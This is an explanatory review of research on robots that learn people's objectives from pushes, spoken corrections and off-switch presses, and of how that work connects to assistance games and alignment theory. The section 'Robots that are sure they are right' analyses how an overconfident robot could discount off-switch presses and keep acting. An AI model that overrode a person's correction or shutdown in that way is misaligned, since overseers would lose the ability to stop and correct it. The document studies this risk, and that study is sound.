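| All features | Similar on the table task; higher than feature traces on the laptop task; higher than both on the cup task |
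| One feature missing | Lower than feature traces on the table task, with no significant difference from coactive learning; lower than both on the other two |
| No features | Lower than both on all three tasks |

A good list of features is therefore still useful, because the robot does not have to learn what matters from a handful of examples. The network is the better choice when the list is incomplete.

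It also has other drawbacks. The robot retrains after each input and uses the result on its next attempt, so unlike the 2017 robot, it cannot change course during the task. The training adds up corrections one by one, so it ignores the links between pushes that mattered with the grocery bag. It also assumes that people's inputs are right on average. If someone cannot reach across a table and always stops short, the robot will learn to stop short too. Mehta and Losey added that they could not guarantee the robot would learn behavior that is safe around people unless designers limited its speed or position.

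### Changing the learning rule to tolerate bad pushes

In *StROL* (2023), Mehta, Meng and colleagues, including Bajcsy and Losey, returned to known features and learning during the task. They focused on people who push badly. Someone who pushes the arm too far from a pitcher may teach it to stay much too far away and then have to pull it back, and the robot can swing back and forth without ever settling.

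Earlier methods fixed a learning rule and hoped that people's pushes would suit it. StROL treats the estimate of θ as a moving object that should come to rest at the person's true weights θ*, and uses control theory to ask which pushes bring it closer. If the error is e = θ* − θ and a push changes θ by α × g, the error shrinks when

α²‖g‖² − 2α(e · g) < 0

The update must point roughly toward θ* without overshooting too far. In an invented case with one weight, θ is 0, θ* is 1 and α is 0.5. A moderate push with g = 1 moves θ to 0.5 and halves the error, but a shove with g = 5 moves θ to 2.5 and raises the error from 1 to 1.5.

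StROL adds a correction term ĝ, so the update becomes α(g + ĝ). For the shove, ĝ = −3 would bring θ to exactly 1. A neural network supplies ĝ after training on simulated people whose true weights are known. The designer provides a prior, which describes how likely different preferences are, and a model of how people err. Training minimizes the total of the expression above over many simulated pushes, so it does not guarantee that every push will reduce the error.

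How the robot interprets a push depends heavily on the prior. If people nearly always want either to avoid the pitcher or to ignore it, the robot can take a clumsy push as a sign of one or the other. But if ĝ is too strong, a person with an unusual preference cannot teach it to the robot. The authors therefore kept ĝ no larger than the original update g.

They first tested StROL on 250 simulated drivers and 100 simulated people correcting a robot arm. StROL beat the basic update, the one-feature-at-a-time rule and the rule that discounts unexplained pushes when these people behaved much as they had in training, with random errors of 10% of the largest action for drivers and 25% for the arm. When the people were noisier and more biased, StROL still beat the other rules on the arm but not on the highway. With the wrong prior, it did about as well as the older rules.

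In the user study, 12 people pushed a Franka arm to teach it three tasks involving a cup, a plate and a pitcher. Each task had three or four weights to learn. StROL significantly reduced regret and the time people spent on corrections, compared with the one-at-a-time rule and the rule that discounts unexplained pushes. Participants also found it more intuitive. With the older rules, some people pushed for a long time to little effect, and others gave up after a few corrections.

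These results favor StROL partly because it had more information. Its prior contained three or four likely objectives, including the correct ones for the first two tasks, and the older rules had no such information. The third task was outside the prior, but the main comparison averaged all three, so it does not show how well StROL handled the unexpected one. The robot was also given every relevant feature, so the comparison did not test Bobu and Bajcsy's rule on the unexplained pushes it was designed for.

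### From pushes to spoken corrections

In *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills*, Christie, Dai and colleagues (2026) had people correct a robot in ordinary language. The robot uses a language model to break an instruction such as "toast food" into steps and write code for each. When it goes wrong, a person stops it and explains the mistake, for instance by telling it to rotate more as it opens the toaster door. The correction changes the notes and example code that the model uses to write the next motion, since there is no θ to update.

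The system, MEMO, keeps these corrections in a database called a skillbook. A language model rewrites each correction to remove needless detail, and MEMO files it under the action and objects involved. Broader advice, such as staying a safe height above the table, goes under a general heading that applies to any task. When a step succeeds, MEMO also stores its code as a template, with parameters in place of specific positions. Before a new step, it retrieves the entries whose actions and objects are closest in meaning to the current ones.

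Between tasks, the language model condenses related entries. Fifty remarks about different doors might become a few general instructions and a function for opening doors. The model discards advice that conflicts with code that has already worked.

Twenty people built the skillbook by correcting a simulated arm on 20 tasks, which produced 224 pieces of feedback. On five new tasks in simulation, with no further help, MEMO succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 42% for the next-best method. Condensing the entries mattered a great deal, because without it the robot retrieved irrelevant advice.

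On a real robot arm, people could give up to five corrections per attempt. MEMO succeeded in 88% of 25 attempts, compared with 84% for a version that did not condense its entries and 60% for DROC-V, a version of an earlier system by Sadigh and others that recalls past corrections. The two MEMO versions differed by only one successful attempt, but the full version needed fewer corrections, 1.52 per attempt compared with 2.2. π0.5, a robot model trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 12%, but the paper reports no corrections for it.

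MEMO shares an author and a broad aim with the 2017 work, but it uses a different method and does not cite the earlier papers. It gives up the numerical objective, which lets one person's remark help with tasks that nobody has corrected. Without that objective, however, the robot cannot calculate how strongly a correction supports one objective over another, or how uncertain it should be, so the language model makes those judgments instead.

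The MEMO experiments measured whether the robot completed the task, whereas the earlier studies measured whether it did the task the way a particular person wanted. Combining advice from many people is better suited to completing tasks than to matching one person's preferences. For example, if one person wants a cup carried low but the stored code carries it high without spilling, MEMO could discard that person's request as a conflict.

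Christie, Siddarth Jain and Losey have since brought physical contact back into this line of work with their 2026 paper "Show and tell: Unifying physical demonstrations and language corrections for neuro-symbolic robots", which pairs demonstrations by hand with corrections in words.

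## Corrections as evidence of human values in alignment research

Alignment researchers had thought about inferring values from behavior before the corrections work began. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a researcher's retrospective on the forum LessWrong, describes a naive plan, discussed in the 2010s, to infer a reward function from a huge record of human behavior, such as the internet, and then train an AI to maximize it. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) pointed out two flaws in this kind of plan. A robot that adopts a person's desires as its own will want coffee for itself in the morning, when it should want the person to have coffee. And a person who makes coffee efficiently while a robot watches teaches it badly, because they don't stop to show it where the spare supplies are.

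### The assistance game and what the 2017 method left out

Their alternative was the assistance game. A human and a robot share one reward function, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state of the world s, the human's action a_H, the robot's action a_R and a parameter θ. Both players know how likely each value of θ is at the start, but only the human knows the actual value. At every step, they both see the state, act and then see what the other did. Because they receive the same reward, the robot has an incentive to learn θ and the human has an incentive to teach it, without a designer having to program either goal.

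Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrated the point with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. If the robot assumes that people act as though alone, and starts by treating all values of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, it infers from the two staples only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, for a total reward of 46.92. If the person makes one of each instead, they give up 0.02 at first, but the robot infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51.

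People do seem to teach this way. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a user study in which participants prepared recipes with two robots, one that expected to be taught and one that assumed the participant was acting in isolation. Participants succeeded more often with the first robot and generally preferred it. One participant described choosing ingredients "to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible", whichever robot she was working with.

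In a footnote to their 2021 article, Losey and colleagues called the assistance game the most general formulation of physical interaction between people and robots. Their own method keeps the game's shared reward and hidden θ but drops most of the rest. It replaces the human player, who could adapt their teaching to how the robot learns, with a fixed formula called the noisily rational model. The robot does not probe for information, and it plans as if it were working alone, without predicting how the person will react. They left out that prediction partly on purpose, because a robot that predicted help might plan a path that depended on someone holding it in place.

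These simplifications made the method fast enough to use during contact, but they can cause errors when people teach the robot. Someone who notices that a bigger push changes the robot's behavior more may start to exaggerate. A robot that solved the full game would account for this, but the 2017 robot treats the exaggerated push as an accurate correction and changes its weights too much.

The method's early ties to AI safety were more institutional than intellectual. Bajcsy and colleagues did not cite the assistance game in 2017, although Dragan was an author of both papers. They acknowledged partial funding from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that supports AI safety research, as well as from the US National Science Foundation and the Air Force. Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which works on value alignment, announced the paper in *Anca Dragan Publishes “Learning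 Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction”* (2017). The notice identified Dragan as one of the center's co-principal investigators and reprinted the abstract, but did not discuss what the work might mean for AI safety.

### Every kind of feedback as a choice

The corrections method entered alignment theory more directly through Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. By then researchers had separate methods for learning rewards from demonstrations, comparisons, pushes, spoken instructions and several other signals. Jeon and colleagues proposed that in each case the person is choosing from a set of options, even if nobody has listed them. To interpret the choice, a robot needs to know the options C and a grounding function ψ (psi), which translates each option into something the robot could do. The probability that the person chooses c* is then

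P(c* given r, C) = exp(β × r(ψ(c*))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c)))

where r is the reward function, the sum runs over every option c in C, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best one. This is the noisily rational model again, with the set of options written out.

| What the person does | Options | What each option means for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two paths | The two paths | The path itself |
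| Pushes the arm | Every displacement they could have given it at that moment | The planned path, bent to fit that displacement |
| Presses the off-switch | Press it, or do nothing | Pressing: stop here and stay still. Doing nothing: finish the planned path |

Pressing an off-switch is evidence of what a person values because of the option they didn't choose, which was to let the robot continue. In an invented example, a robot is about to carry coffee over a laptop. Stopping is worth 0, finishing the path is worth 2 if the person doesn't mind and −2 if they do, and β is 1. The formula gives a 12% chance of a press from someone who doesn't mind and an 88% chance from someone who does. If the robot initially thought the two equally likely, it should now be 88% sure that the person minds.

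Because every signal now has the same form, the robot can combine them by multiplying their probabilities, if the signals are independent of each other once the reward is known. It can also work out which kind of feedback would be most informative to ask for. In the environments Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were most useful at first and comparisons became more useful later. They added that people also choose which kind of feedback to give. Someone who hits the off-switch when they could have nudged the arm probably thinks the robot's plan is very bad.

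Their treatment of pushes comes directly from the corrections work. They credited the 2017 paper for the idea that corrections are informative about the reward, and two papers by Losey and O'Malley for the methods of bending the path and tracking uncertainty. They left out the 2017 paper's penalty for effort. Without it, a light push suggests that the person wanted only a small change, when they may just not have wanted to push hard.

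The paper's general argument would hold without corrections, which are one of about nine existing kinds of feedback it covers. But pushes are its first example of feedback where the options are unstated and also have to be translated into robot behavior, so they help to show why the theory needs both parts. This is strong evidence of influence, but not of independent uptake, because Dragan co-wrote both papers.

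### Citations in later work

The corrections method is now part of teaching on human feedback. Bajcsy cites the 2017 paper as the reference for corrections in *Sources of human feedback*, a lecture for a Carnegie Mellon course on interactive robotics, alongside papers on demonstrations, comparisons, language and the off-switch. Much of the lecture derives the method step by step, and the lecture then covers ways to unify these kinds of feedback. The course schedule put reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train AI assistants on people's judgments, in a later class labeled "alignment".

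Recent work on assistance games comes from a different line of research. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) presented these games as an alternative to RLHF that removes incentives for an assistant to deceive its user. It noted that researchers had explored them only in simple settings, and set out to solve more complex ones. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a version in which a person and an assistant interact repeatedly. The person sees a state of the world that is hidden from the assistant, which observes only the person's actions. The paper measured success by "assistance regret", the gap between the total reward the pair earned and what the best joint strategy would have earned in hindsight.

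Both papers build on the 2016 game, which is older than the corrections method. Dragan co-wrote *AssistanceZero*, but shared authorship and a common origin do not make the 2017 robot research a source of these results.

Robotics researchers at Yale have relied more heavily on the corrections papers. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) cited them for the view that corrections are intentional and reveal the parameters of an objective. The model of human behavior they set out to test also came from this literature.

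### Copying a correction and inferring a reason

Another family of methods learns when people step in, but it has separate origins. Stéphane Ross and colleagues published DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) in 2011. In this method, a robot runs its current controller, an expert supplies the right action for the situations it gets into, and the robot retrains on the enlarged dataset. In some later versions, the expert decides when to take over. Mehta and Losey list Ross's work and several successors among methods that learn from both demonstrations and corrections.

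DAgger trains a controller to reproduce the expert's action in similar situations, whereas the 2017 method infers an objective and plans from it. In an example from Losey and colleagues, a person pushes the arm closer to one table, and the robot then moves closer to a second table too. Copying the expert's actions has the advantage of requiring no list of features and no theory of why the person intervened.

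A correction may also be a poor example to copy. In *When, Where, and What to Correct*, Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026) had people use a handheld controller to adjust a humanoid robot's movements as it stacked trays, inserted a marker into a groove and stacked cups. Their system, ARC, uses the corrections to learn when the robot needs help and which directions of movement are worth trying. It then learns the adjustment itself by trial and error, using a reward for completing the task.

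ARC raised the average success rate from 33.3% to 75%. A controller that copied the human adjustments succeeded in 3 of 12 attempts at stacking trays, compared with 7 for the original controller and 12 for ARC. On the other two tasks, the copying controller did better than the original but worse than ARC. ARC had one advantage in this comparison, because it searched only two or three directions of movement while the copying controller had to predict all seven joints.

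The task reward in Singh and colleagues' study came from the experimenters, so the study did not infer what the person values. They cited the Yale timing study but not the corrections papers. ARC is therefore closer to this second tradition, although it also addresses what a correction means.

### How far a cup's path can stand for a value

One objection to treating this research as work on value alignment is that a preference about a cup's path is a very limited example of a human value. The person wants one thing, knows what it is and can see at once whether the robot is doing it. Few people are affected, and nobody has to weigh one person's interests against another's.

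Because these tasks are simple, experimenters can specify the right answer and measure how far the robot is from it, which they could not do with someone's view of a good life. The mistakes they find, such as learning from the accidental part of a push, could also affect a system that learns about more serious matters. But success with cups is weak evidence that the method would work for those matters. Jeon and colleagues acknowledged that most systems have several stakeholders and that combining their preferences ethically remains an open problem. They also noted that letting users reshape a robot's reward takes control away from its designers, which may suit a home robot but not an autonomous car.

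The assumption that people know what they want is doubtful even for one person. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied a robot helping a person who must discover their own reward by trying things. They observed that methods that assume people act nearly optimally can fail here. Someone who has never had a robot carry their coffee might push its arm down, find that the lower path crowds their keyboard, and push it back up. The 2017 robot would treat both pushes as evidence about a single fixed θ, although the first was only an experiment.

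The robot arm also differs from today's large neural networks. Its designers gave it an explicit θ and a planner that uses θ, so anyone can inspect what it has learned. A network trained to perform well may not contain such an estimate or treat it as uncertain. So even if the arm responds properly to corrections, a network trained on human feedback might not.

### Robots that are sure they are right

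A robot that reasons correctly from its assumptions can still discount a person who is right. If the robot in the coffee example starts out 99% sure that the person doesn't mind, one press of the off-switch reduces this only to 93%, so by its own calculation it should carry on if it gets the chance. It needs three presses before it thinks the person probably minds. If it also believes that people press buttons almost at random, with β at 0.1, it needs 23 presses. If it gives no probability at all to the person minding, no number of presses will persuade it.

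A robot can reasonably discount a correction when its confidence is justified, because people make mistakes and a robot that treats every accidental press as deliberate will learn the wrong reward. But that confidence comes from the robot's own assumptions, which may be wrong. Jeon and colleagues warned that a robot with a bad model of the person could infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

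The original 2017 robot largely avoids this problem because its step size α is fixed. The twentieth push can move the weights as far as the first, even if the robot's estimate seems settled. The fixed step size also means that the robot never gets better at ignoring accidental pushes. Later versions are somewhat less open to correction. Losey and O'Malley's Kalman filter learns less from a push when it is already confident, and Bobu and Bajcsy's method learns less when no known feature explains the push.

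In all of these systems, the arm still yields when the person pushes it, whatever the robot's estimate of θ. A software agent has no equivalent unless its designers build one, such as an off-switch that works regardless of what the agent infers about the person pressing it.

### When people decide to intervene

Researchers at Yale have tested more directly the assumption that people are noisily rational. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to supervise a robot arm as it placed colored shapes into matching holes. Each person watched 64 attempts and could push the arm whenever they chose. The robot's own plan would have succeeded 75% of the time for half of the participants and 25% of the time for the other half. The researchers also varied how easily participants could tell from the arm's motion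 where it was going. They told participants that the robot was learning from them, but it followed preset paths.

People withheld necessary corrections from the incompetent robot (p < 0.0001) and gave the competent one more unnecessary corrections (p = 0.0171). The researchers had expected people to trust the competent robot and miss some of its errors, but people were more sensitive to its flaws, except when its motion hid its goal. More precise corrections took more physical effort, which supports the common assumption that people trade precision against effort.

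Needless corrections are a problem for the 2017 robot, which treats each one as evidence that its objective is wrong. If people become more demanding as a robot improves, the robot may get worse evidence as it approaches the right weights. The study does not establish this, because each participant saw only one level of competence. Missing corrections are less of a problem for the 2017 robot, which changes nothing when nobody pushes it, but they could mislead a robot built on reward-rational choice, which can treat a person's inaction as approval of its plan.

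The 2026 timing study used 3,585 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm in the same kind of task. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald trained a neural network to predict when a person would step in, using seven measures of the robot's motion, including how directly it headed for the goal, how steadily it moved and how close its path was to optimal. The network predicted interventions better than a network given only the optimality measure, which represented the noisily rational model. Removing optimality from the seven measures made predictions worse for all but the earliest group of corrections, so people respond to optimality as well as to other aspects of the motion.

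This result counts against only a narrow version of the model, because the researchers defined optimality by path length, and a noisily rational person might also care about steady or predictable motion. It is also weaker evidence against the 2017 update rule than it might seem, because that rule interprets how someone pushes and ignores when they start. The study suggests that ignoring timing wastes information. Timing helped the network infer the person's goal from the first moment of a push, except when the data included corrections from the very end of the motion. Timing added nothing once the researchers knew where the person had let go.

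Wang and Fitzgerald, in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, later went further by dropping the assumption that a correction is close to optimal. They treated it as a set of comparisons in which the corrected motion is better than what the robot was about to do, and each moment before the intervention is worse than the one before it. They trained networks to assign values that fit these comparisons, using 876 corrections from the 120 participants. They had excluded corrections that began in the last tenth of the robot's motion, which removed most of the data. Correcting that late leaves the robot little of the current task to improve, although in this task a misplaced shape may not be obvious until the end.

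Comparisons from after the intervention were especially good for inferring the person's goal, and those from before it were best for predicting when the person would step in. A combined model did well at both and worked about equally well for people whose data it had not seen. Scoring the motion with a weighted sum of features, as the 2017 robot does, worked much worse than scoring it with a neural network. For moment-by-moment comparisons after the intervention, the error in the inferred goal (measured as KL divergence, where 0 is perfect) was 1.574 with a weighted sum and 0.073 with a network. The features described the robot's motion relative to its goal, so a weighted sum might do better with features like those in the cup tasks. No robot has yet acted on the values these networks learned, so it is unknown whether people would have to correct such a robot less.
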